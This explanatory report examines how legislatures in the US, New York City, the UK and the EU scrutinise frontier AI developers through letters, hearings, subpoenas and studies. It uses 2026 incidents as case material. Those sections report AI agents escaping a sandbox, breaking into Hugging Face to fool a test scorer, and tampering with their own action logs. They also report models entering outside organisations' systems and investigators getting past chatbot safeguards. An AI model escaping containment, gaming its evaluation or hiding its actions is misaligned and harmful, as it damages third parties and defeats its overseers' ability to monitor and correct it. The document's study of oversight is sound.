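# How legislatures monitor frontier AI developers: hearings, company visits and in-house studies

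## What legislatures need to know about AI developers, and why it is hard to find out

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Legislatures have to decide what rules these companies should follow, but the companies know far more about their own systems than any lawmaker does, and lawmakers cannot easily find out what they need to know. Political scientists call this an information asymmetry. Lawmakers have three main tools of their own for reducing it: hearings, company visits and studies by legislative staff.

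The gap between what AI developers know and what legislatures know became unusually visible in July 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems.

### The July 2026 incidents

The attack was first made public by a victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, models that can act on computers without a person directing each step. Hugging Face had told the police but did not know whose model the attacker was using.

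On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while the company was testing how well they could hack. Staff had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet, and had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched code packages for the sandbox, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get a better test result. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI said a week later it had never intended to release.

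After that news, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, so unlike in OpenAI's case, the models did not defeat a barrier. Their instructions told them that they had no internet connection. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

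Much of the earlier history became public only on 26 August, with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Put together with the other two companies' accounts, it gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the Anthropic incidents | Nobody, as far as the public record goes |
| Late May | OpenAI agents reach the internet and leave messages for one another | A team inside OpenAI |
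| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, without the developer's name |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to trace the attack to its own models | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
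| 30 July | Anthropic discloses them | The public |

A legislator who followed the field closely in early July would have had only general warnings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already published findings that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recalls that in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to. A well-briefed committee could therefore have asked about containment, but no public source reported that OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet since May. From 16 July the committee could have known that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose they were. It could have learned nothing about the Anthropic incidents before 30 July. The two organisations that Anthropic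 first managed to reach could not have warned it, because they had not noticed the intrusions.

The law also did not clearly require anyone to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to tell a state office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026) found in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They thought it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack qualified, but a state official told a committee hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned what it did from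 OpenAI and Anthropic that July only because the companies chose to publish it. According to KQED, nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often similar things have happened at companies that kept quiet.

### Legislatures, governments and regulators

A legislature may be a parliament, a congress, a state assembly or a city council. It passes laws, approves public spending and holds the government to account. The government, or executive, carries out the laws through its departments. A regulator is a public agency with specific legal powers over an industry, such as the power to demand records, inspect premises or impose fines. Legislatures can create regulators and question them, but they rarely have the same day-to-day powers over companies.

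California's legislature passed SB 53, which the governor signed, but it is the last to receive information under the law. The Office of Emergency Services, part of the governor's administration, receives the incident reports. The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, investigated OpenAI after the July attack and sued it in November. From January 2027 the emergency office will send the legislature a yearly report on incidents with the identifying details removed, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny. Developers also send the office confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, and the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack restricts those reports to personnel with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena object to restrictions of this kind in state laws, arguing that information does little good in an agency with limited authority to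 act on it.

Legislatures are therefore interested in tools they control themselves. They use most of these tools through committees, which are small groups of legislators with a set remit who take evidence and report to the whole chamber. In a hearing, a committee questions witnesses, usually in public. The witnesses' answers are called oral evidence, and what they or others send in is called written evidence. On a company visit, legislators or their staff go to a developer's premises with the company's consent, but they have no right to inspect anything. An in-house study is research that the legislature's own staff or research bodies carry out or commission.

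### What lawmakers need to find out

Five questions come up again and again, and the events of 2026 supply an example of each.

- What can the models do? One plain version is whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a real company's software and exploit it with no person directing the attack. Until July the evidence came mainly from tests in simulated networks. Then OpenAI's models did it to Hugging Face.
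- How well do the safeguards work? In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to get help with planning attacks from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that they got past the protections and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few to rank the products.
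- What has gone wrong? California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had made public, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A Vietnamese newspaper relaying NBC News, in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, gives the public number as 27.
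- Which models does the company use internally? The prototype that drove most of the Hugging Face attack was never a product, so a law that applied only when a model went on sale would have missed it.
- What does the company plan next? In August OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached a critical safety threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own, and that it had paused some internal work on the model, Fortune (2026) reported. Bills take months or years to pass, so lawmakers are often writing rules for models that do not exist when they start.

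### Three gaps in knowledge

The complaint that lawmakers "don't understand AI" conflates three problems: some facts are held only by the company, some are public but take technical skill to interpret, and some are not yet known to anyone. More information from the company solves only the first problem, and someone still has to get the company to provide it.

OpenAI holds many of the facts about the July incidents. Its technical report omitted the exact instructions that its staff had given the models, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. How OpenAI discovered the problem is also in dispute. According to its published account, its own security alert on 19 July set off the investigation, but according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*,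 OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Internal logs and emails would presumably settle the matter. The attorney general says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas (formal orders to hand over documents) with little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with his office.

Outsiders whom OpenAI let in saw more, though on agreed terms. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They looked mostly at one week in July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

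A developer may also hold information that its leaders don't know about. A team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed. If a committee had asked the chief executive in June whether any agents had escaped, the answer might well have been a sincere "no". At Anthropic, the records of its April incident sat in storage for about three months before staff looked for them, and staff then found all three cases in roughly a day. Asking Anthropic during those months whether such an incident had happened would have produced a truthful but useless answer. Legislatures would do better to ask any developer whether it has checked for such incidents, how, and when it last did so.

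Publication can make the skills problem worse. On 26 August OpenAI released 37 pages on the attack, and METR and Redwood released 91. A legislator without technical staff then had 128 pages to read, and the details matter. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood found the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, including OpenAI's own, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents also put a large effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions.

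This matters because SB 53's fourth category depends on deception, though a lay reader may see only a quibble about motive. In July, Arnold and Llerena had noted that public reporting did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports bear directly on that point, but they do not prove that the law applied, since the test of increased catastrophic risk would still have to be met. Sixteen days before those reports came out, the state's official had told the hearing that the attack fell below the threshold. Only someone who can read both the statute and the technical findings would see that the question might deserve a second look. To close this gap, a legislature needs such people on its staff or within its reach, and extra disclosure will not replace them.

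Legislatures also need answers that nobody has. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether such misbehaviour stems from particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says it tests a model before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

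Government specialists are in the same position. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. In late July, during a hacking exercise run by AISI itself, models from OpenAI and another developer went outside the permitted area. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model. AISI's staff had deliberately switched on internet access to make the test realistic, and had not told the agents which uses were allowed.

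A company cannot give an answer it does not have, but it can let outside researchers run its models and read the complete records, as METR asks. Over time, that access may provide the answer. A committee can also get the company to say on the record that it does not know, which is useful when the company is about to train a more capable model.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists usually distinguish two ways a legislature can watch people who know more than it does. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) described them in a study of the US Congress and federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators regularly examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, to catch problems and discourage new ones. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules and channels for other people to complain, and act when somebody does. The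 Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists whistleblowers, interest groups and constituents among those who raise the alarm.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reason to prefer "fire alarms" (complaints from outsiders) to "police patrols" (routine inspections). Patrols use up time on conduct that nobody objects to, whereas alarms direct legislators to problems that people already care about, and others do most of the work of finding them. On this view, a shortage of routine inspections does not prove that Congress is neglecting oversight. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described a field split between scholars who assumed that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators and those who assumed that oversight was enough to stop them.

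The theory needs care when applied to private companies, because a legislature has much less power over a developer than over the agencies it creates, funds and can order to open their files. Alarms also depend on somebody outside being close enough to notice a problem. Hugging Face noticed one, although it could not identify the source. The organisations that Claude models entered did not notice, and the developer raised the alarm after a competitor had come forward first. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, but its threshold is so high that July's events did not meet it. Journalists fill some of the gap. When House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in August, they relied partly on a press report that staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*.

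Hearings on AI developers have mostly been fire-alarm oversight. California held its 10 August hearing because the attack had become news. Hearings would work as patrols if a committee called the same companies every year, whatever the headlines, and asked them the same questions. A company visit looks like a patrol, since legislators go and see for themselves, but the company agrees to the visit and can decide what to show them.

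In-house studies come closest to examining AI systems directly. A senator requested the GAO's safeguard tests, and the investigators chose products using survey and web-traffic data and tested them under cover. They could do this because anyone can open an account with ChatGPT or Claude, but nobody in Congress could have opened an account to use the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

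## Getting companies to appear and hand over documents

A committee that wants testimony or documents from a company usually starts with a private request. If that fails, it can invite the company publicly, threaten a formal order (a subpoena in the US, a summons in the UK), issue the order and finally try to enforce it. Disobeying the order can amount to contempt, the offence of defying or obstructing a legislature. Most disputes end before the committee tries to enforce an order, because the company risks its reputation and the committee risks showing that it can't force the company to comply.

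### Requests and invitations

Any legislator can send a letter, and it takes little effort. In August 2026 letters were nearly the only tool Democrats in the US House of Representatives had, because Republicans controlled the chamber. On 10 August, after the July incidents, 19 Democrats led by Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange open hearings at which the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic would testify under oath, according to MeriTalk.

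Larger groups wrote to the two companies directly. Reuters counted 29 signatures on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the letter to Anthropic (MeriTalk counted 23). The members asked OpenAI how it monitors its agents during testing and whether the models had evaded its safety controls. They asked Anthropic what safety protocols it had adopted since its own incidents, and complained that it had not released the relevant logs.

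Both companies answered within about three weeks. On 2 September, Casar acknowledged that they had sent some information but said neither had been as transparent as he had asked (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). He could not compel them to send the rest, so he asked again publicly.

The letters were still worth sending because a written answer commits the company to a version of events that a committee with stronger powers can test later. But a partial answer may reduce the pressure on the company, because it can then say that it has cooperated with Congress.

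A public invitation puts pressure on a company to appear, because people will see if it refuses. But a company that appears voluntarily can negotiate the terms. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), accepted an invitation from the European Parliament in May 2018, the leaders of its political groups asked all their questions first, which took about an hour. Zuckerberg then gave a single combined answer in less than half an hour, which let him skip any questions he liked.

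### The threat: Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia designs the chips that most frontier AI developers use to train their models, though it is not a frontier developer itself. In autumn 2026 Congress was investigating how some advanced American chips had reached China despite export controls. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling. US officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence.

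The Republican chairs of three House committees first asked Huang for a briefing on 4 November, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). On 12 November they wrote again, asking for a closed, fully transcribed interview on 1 December. They gave him until 8 p.m. the next day to accept in writing, "or a subpoena will be issued". They sent a similar letter to Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. One of the chairs, Brian Mast, told reporters the same day that Huang had agreed to testify.

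A threat like this is quick and leaves room for a deal. The committees got a long interview on a fixed date without fighting over a subpoena, and Huang avoided public questioning, at least in that session. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that a transcribed interview "should not replace a public hearing" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Huang did face a public hearing two days later, but before a Senate committee.

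### Who can issue a subpoena in Congress

A congressional subpoena can demand testimony, documents or both. House and Senate rules give committees the power to issue one. The inquiry must fall within the committee's remit and have a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether a new law is needed. Many House committees let the chair issue subpoenas alone, while others require a vote. The majority party controls the process either way, because it holds the chairs and most of the votes.

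A minority member can propose a subpoena but can win the vote only if some majority members vote for it or are absent. In June 2025 Stephen Lynch, a Democrat, moved to subpoena Elon Musk during a hearing on the federal government's use of AI. Republicans suspended the hearing while they struggled to bring in enough members to vote, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Acting Ranking Member Lynch Moves to Subpoena Musk* (2025).

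Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also reports that Democrats and outside groups have put AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents on the oversight agenda. Ramirez, who could only ask for hearings in August, now hopes to chair the Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee. Democrats could therefore order answers to the questions in the August letters.

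The calendar also matters because House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends. A company that received one in December 2026 could try to hold out for a few weeks and make the new committee start again. That tactic looks unattractive when the incoming majority is more eager to investigate than the outgoing one. Nvidia seems to have anticipated such a majority, since, according to Lau and colleagues, it looked for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers before Huang's testimony.

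It is less clear which committee would lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special AI panel as of October, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Several committees may send overlapping demands to the same few companies, which would create more work for everyone without necessarily producing better answers.

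### What the oath adds

A witness who swears to tell the truth and then knowingly lies about something important commits perjury. The Congressional Research Service (2007), which advises Congress, lists laws against false statements and against obstructing a committee alongside the perjury law. The false-statements law can apply to an unsworn interview or a letter sent in response to a committee's investigation. An AI company that knowingly gave false answers to a committee's written questions could therefore be prosecuted even if nobody from the company had taken an oath.

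These laws punish lies, but they do little about vagueness. To charge a witness for saying "I do not recall", a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness did recall. The laws also work much better for statements of fact than for promises. Investigators can look up the result if an executive swears that a model passed a certain test, but they can check very little if the executive swears that the company will always put safety first.

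### Contempt and its three routes

If a witness defies a congressional subpoena, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to enforce it.

In criminal contempt, the House or Senate refers the case to the Justice Department. A person who wilfully refuses to appear or to answer a relevant question faces up to a year in jail and a fine, according to PolicyRisk's *Congressional Investigations & Contempt of Congress* (2026). A conviction punishes the witness but does not produce the missing evidence, and prosecution depends on officials who work for the president. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months after defying a House subpoena, but the department has declined to prosecute in other cases. In Huang's case, the decision would have fallen to the administration of a president who had just lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as chief executive.

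Civil enforcement means asking a federal court to order a witness to comply. If the witness still refuses, the judge can impose penalties until they do. This route is better suited to getting documents, but it is slow. The Congressional Research Service (2012) warned that lawsuits against government officials may take too long to protect Congress's interests. Companies have fewer defences than officials, since they cannot claim the president's privilege to keep advice confidential, but they can still cause long delays.

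The best precedent for a technology company is Backpage, a classified advertising website that a Senate subcommittee investigated over sex trafficking. The subcommittee subpoenaed its chief executive for documents in October 2015. He refused, the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena in court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The company then handed over more than a million pages. In its January 2017 report, the subcommittee used them to show that Backpage had been deleting incriminating words from advertisements before publishing them. Backpage's executives refused to answer questions at the hearing, citing their right not to incriminate themselves, so the subcommittee relied on the documents instead.

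That took 15 months. On the same timetable, a subpoena issued straight after the July 2026 incidents would have led to a report in October 2027, when the models involved would probably be several generations old.

The third route, inherent contempt, lets the House or Senate have its own officers arrest a witness and then hold the trial itself. Neither chamber has used this power since 1935, and Garvey (2019), in *Congressional Subpoenas*, called it "long-dormant". A company's lawyers are unlikely to worry much about it.

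### What the Huang interview produced

The committees never had to test whether they could enforce a subpoena against Huang, because he appeared. He answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December before the chairs and senior Democrats of two committees, with a lawyer for each, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The third committee, on intelligence, did not take part because its chair withdrew it.

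Three days later the committees released a 253-page transcript. They counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", together about one a page, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026). The count is embarrassing, but it doesn't measure evasion because it doesn't separate a fair "I don't know" from a convenient one. A chief executive may not know the names of a customer's subsidiaries, for example. Calling Teter the next day was sensible, since a company's top lawyer may know things that its chief executive doesn't.

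The interview did produce some facts. According to Meeks, Huang said he did not dispute that smuggling was taking place, which he had previously denied. He described a phone call in which Vice President JD Vance offered to reassure Nvidia's board about his return. He gave the committees a White House memo advising him on his testimony. He also said he had learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and that he did not know why. The committees could now put that answer to the people who had made the decision.

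The transcript also corrected the lawmakers' account of the interview, which would probably have stood otherwise. On the evening of the interview, they said that Huang had been regularly deleting messages, including those with the president. According to the transcript, as reported by KPBS, he said that he routinely deleted messages but could not recall whether he had deleted any with the president.

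Huang promised to preserve his messages from then on, but that does not recover the ones already gone. In their first letter, committees should ask for relevant records to be kept, weeks before any dispute about an interview begins. For AI developers, those records include logs of what agents did as well as staff emails and chat messages.

### New York City, October 2026

The New York City Council gave these methods their fullest test on frontier developers. Its Speaker, Julie Menin, had often talked about stronger oversight, but City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) reported in August that she had issued no subpoenas in eight months. In September she took the rare step of convening all 51 members as one committee, and invited five AI companies to discuss the risks of their products and ten proposed city laws.

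Meta confirmed in late September that it would attend. Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the Council threatened them with subpoenas (CNBC, reposted by Ya Libnan, 2026). SpaceX did not respond, so the Council issued a subpoena requiring Musk or another representative of the company's AI division to testify. Menin told CBS News that SpaceX replied with a letter saying it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing (*New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*).

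The hearing on 5 October ran for ten hours and eight minutes and had 106 speakers, including former employees of the developers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). The company witnesses testified under oath. Three of them worked on policy, and only Anthropic sent someone from the technical side, according to Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026), published that morning.

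Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". The table lists their replies, drawn from KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

| Company | What brought it | Witness | Answer on quantifying catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Invitation | Shane Cahill, AI policy and legislation | Did not want to be imprecise |
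| Google | Threat of a subpoena | Alice Friend, AI and emerging technology policy | The science is not rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI | Threat of a subpoena | Morgan Dwyer, policy development and operations | Did not know, and did not think the number mattered |
| Anthropic | Threat of a subpoena | Logan Graham, head of the Frontier Red Team | Has worked on measuring risks for four years, and publishes its view of how likely some threats are |
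| SpaceX | Subpoena, then notice of court action | Nobody on 5 October | Not present |

Dwyer's answer caused the most trouble. She said a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable, and that nobody should train a model without an "extremely strong case" that humans can keep it under control. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage. Menin concluded that none of the four companies could put a number on the risk.

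Menin had reason to be annoyed, but her summary missed some differences between the answers. Friend was describing a gap in the science, which a subpoena cannot fill. Graham said that Anthropic publishes estimates for particular kinds of threat, so the Council could have asked for those and the working behind them. Dwyer refused to give a number but stated a standard, which can be more useful to a legislature than a percentage. The obvious next step would be to ask OpenAI for the written case that its latest model meets that standard. The question, at least as reported, was also very broad, with no period, type of catastrophe or model specified.

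Menin also asked the four witnesses to promise that their companies would hold back any model that failed an internal test, or an outside evaluation by a body the company had not chosen. ABC Color's account includes no plain "yes". Dwyer said that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe, that it works with outside evaluators and with the US and UK governments, and that it had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. Graham called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process. OpenAI's answer leaves the final decision with the company, which is what Menin wanted to change.

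An oath is useful for a factual claim like Dwyer's about past delays. A committee can ask whether OpenAI held back particular models, which ones, for how long and what changed. Dwyer also conceded that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough to make AI safe, and said that OpenAI supports rules for frontier models. That helps any legislator arguing for a bill, especially as President Trump had signed a voluntary agreement with the industry only days earlier. Menin seemed frustrated by the lack of direct answers about who should be liable when a model causes serious financial harm or death.

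SpaceX's absence put the Council's credibility at risk. Menin called it a "direct violation of the subpoena", and the Council formally notified the company that it would ask the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to enforce the subpoena. EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York* reports that the company then asked for a meeting and agreed to testify. Menin said this took two days, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*.

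Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior director of government affairs at SpaceX, appeared by video before the Council's technology committee on 16 October. Menin called her testimony "unacceptable" and not credible, according to EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX*. Castillo Madrid avoided questions about the dismissal of a former employee who had testified against the company. When she said that SpaceX was focused on safety, Menin replied that she had used Grok, the company's chatbot, to make sexualised images of her own face in seconds.

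The Council got all five companies on the record within 11 days, which is fast compared with Congress. There is little sign that compulsion made any company more forthcoming. Meta came willingly and its reported answer on risk was the least detailed of the four, while Anthropic came under threat of a subpoena and gave the most detailed. SpaceX, the only company to receive a subpoena, sent a government affairs specialist who satisfied nobody. The subpoena let SpaceX choose its representative, so it could comply without sending anyone who builds or tests the models.

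The Council's legal power also remains untested. Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta* notes that the Council can investigate matters that concern the city. A company could argue that the safety of a model trained in another state does not concern the city. SpaceX gave way before a judge had to rule on that argument, so another company might still make it.

### The United Kingdom: a broad power with weak enforcement

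Most House of Commons committees have the power to "send for persons, papers and records". They nearly always begin with an invitation. If a witness refuses, the committee can issue a summons, which an official called the Serjeant at Arms delivers. This can work well on people who are in the country and care about their reputation there. In July 2011, Rupert and James Murdoch turned down an invitation to discuss phone hacking at their newspapers, received a summons, and appeared within days.

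Enforcement is the weak point. A committee cannot punish anyone itself and has to report the matter to the full House. The Commons can still imprison people for contempt in theory, but it last did so in 1880 and last fined anybody in 1666, so in practice it expresses disapproval. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in 2018. The Commons found him in contempt and admonished him in April 2019, and by the end of July he was the prime minister's chief adviser.

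A summons also has no force abroad, as the same committee found when it investigated Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to attend. In April 2018 he sent his chief technology officer, who by the committee's count left about 40 points without a full answer. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, then warned that Zuckerberg would receive a summons the next time he entered the UK. In November lawmakers from nine countries met in London to question him, but he did not attend. The committee's final report accused him of showing contempt for Parliament, but the accusation had no legal consequences.

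Collins had more success with documents. Six4Three, a small app company, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained a large set of Facebook's internal emails, which the court had sealed. In November 2018 Collins learned that Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, was visiting London. The Serjeant at Arms went to his hotel with an order to hand over the papers. When Kramer did not comply, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could face a fine or imprisonment. He then handed over the papers.

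On 5 December the committee published about 250 pages, which showed that Facebook had given certain companies special access to data about users' friends after closing it to others. Facebook complained that Six4Three had selected the documents to tell a misleading story. That worry is reasonable because Six4Three was suing the company, and a committee in this position should ask the company for the rest of the correspondence. Even so, the committee learned things from the emails that Facebook's own witnesses had not told it.

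The method could work for AI. Other organisations hold some of the records of the July 2026 incidents. Hugging Face has its own logs of the attack, and Irregular, the testing firm, worked on Anthropic's evaluations. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a summons could reach their British staff, but not Sam Altman or Dario Amodei in California.

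British politicians have argued for years about whether to put these powers into law. In 2013 a committee of both Houses advised against it, partly to avoid drawing the courts into Parliament's business. The Commons Committee of Privileges disagreed in 2021 and published a draft bill that would make it a crime to ignore a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse. It stood by the proposal in 2022 after a consultation, but that Parliament ended in 2024 without passing the bill. The bill would have made a summons enforceable inside the UK, but it would have done little about executives who stay abroad.

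### The European Parliament: taking away the badge

The European Parliament has even less power to compel companies. Its ordinary committees can invite anyone but cannot make a private company attend. It can also set up a committee of inquiry into breaches or bad administration of EU law. Such a committee can ask national governments and EU institutions for officials and documents, but it cannot punish a company that stays away. In 2012 the Parliament proposed giving these committees the power to summon witnesses, with penalties for refusal, but the member states' governments and the European Commission did not give the required consent.

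The European Parliament does control access to its buildings. In February 2024 it withdrew the access badges of 14 Amazon lobbyists after the company declined several invitations from the employment committee, which wanted to question it about working conditions in its warehouses. Amazon said it was disappointed and wanted to keep talking to members. The Parliament had done the same to Monsanto's lobbyists in 2017, when the agrochemical company refused to attend a hearing.

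This sanction takes little effort to impose and needs no court. It is also better targeted than it might look, because it affects the part of the company that wants something from legislators. But Amazon's staff could still meet members elsewhere, and trade associations could still speak for the company inside Parliament. Losing its badges would inconvenience an AI developer trying to influence EU rules, but would hardly persuade it to hand over its internal test results.

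### Cooperation or compulsion

The main arguments for relying on cooperation are speed and expertise. Because OpenAI gave them access, METR and Redwood Research could publish their review of the Hugging Face attack about five weeks after the company admitted its part. A committee seeking the same material through the courts could have waited more than a year. A government that wants developers to keep letting AISI test their models also has reason not to treat them all as hostile witnesses. Legal risk also makes witnesses cautious. California is suing OpenAI, and anything its staff tell a legislature under oath could be used in that case, so its lawyers will advise them to say as little as possible.

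According to Lau and colleagues, a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the US House of Representatives plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. A caucus is an informal group of members with no power to issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what those contacts share voluntarily.

The main argument against relying on goodwill is that the least cooperative company gets the least scrutiny. If the Council in New York had only sent invitations, it would have heard from Meta but not from the other four companies. Cooperation also gives the company a say over the terms, as OpenAI had with METR and Redwood's review. Some companies may even want a subpoena, because it can make it easier to release documents covered by confidentiality agreements with customers or testers. Lawyers call this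 a "friendly" subpoena.

The evidence so far suggests that requests work best when the company believes an order will follow. Huang, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all agreed to appear when threatened, and SpaceX agreed once the Council was ready to go to court. The Democrats' August letters carried no such threat and got partial answers.

Orders for documents have worked better than orders for people to testify. The Backpage and Six4Three papers revealed conduct that the companies' witnesses had not described, whereas New York's subpoena to SpaceX produced only brief news coverage. Orders for documents can also fail, as the California attorney general's complaint about OpenAI's response to his subpoenas suggests. A committee is more likely to get the documents it wants if it names them exactly, such as the logs of one incident or the test results for one model, and asks for a list of everything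 the company is withholding.

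## Choosing witnesses

In New York, most of the companies sent policy or government affairs staff to speak for them. A committee can instead ask a company to send a particular person to a hearing, and it can give some of the witness seats to people who have left the company or never worked there.

### What each kind of witness can offer

| Witness | What they know | What they want | What limits their answers |
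|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Strategy, spending and the reasons for big decisions | To protect the company and influence the law | Lawyers' advice, trade secrets |
| Policy staff | The company's positions and the bills that affect it | To win legislators over | Agreed company positions |
| Serving safety researcher | How the tests work and what they found | To do the work well and keep the job | The company's permission |
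| Former employee | How the company worked until they left | Often, to change the company or the law | Confidentiality agreements |
| Independent evaluator | How good the tests are, often at several developers | To keep getting access | Terms agreed with each developer |
| Academic | Published research and lessons from other fields | Influence, sometimes funding | Little access to inside facts |
| Government official | Test results and reports that companies give the state | To defend the department's record | Secrecy rules and government policy |
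| Person affected | What a system did to them | Redress or a change in the law | Lawsuits and settlements |

The most senior witness is often not the best informed. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board, but the company's leaders still did not know about it in July. Chief executives are still the right people to question about decisions that only they can make, such as how much computing power safety work receives.

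Policy staff know the company's public positions well, but they take no part in many internal decisions. At the New York hearing, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI was asked about a report that the company had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer said she had played no part in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason. That may well be true, but it means the Council needed to question whoever made the decision.

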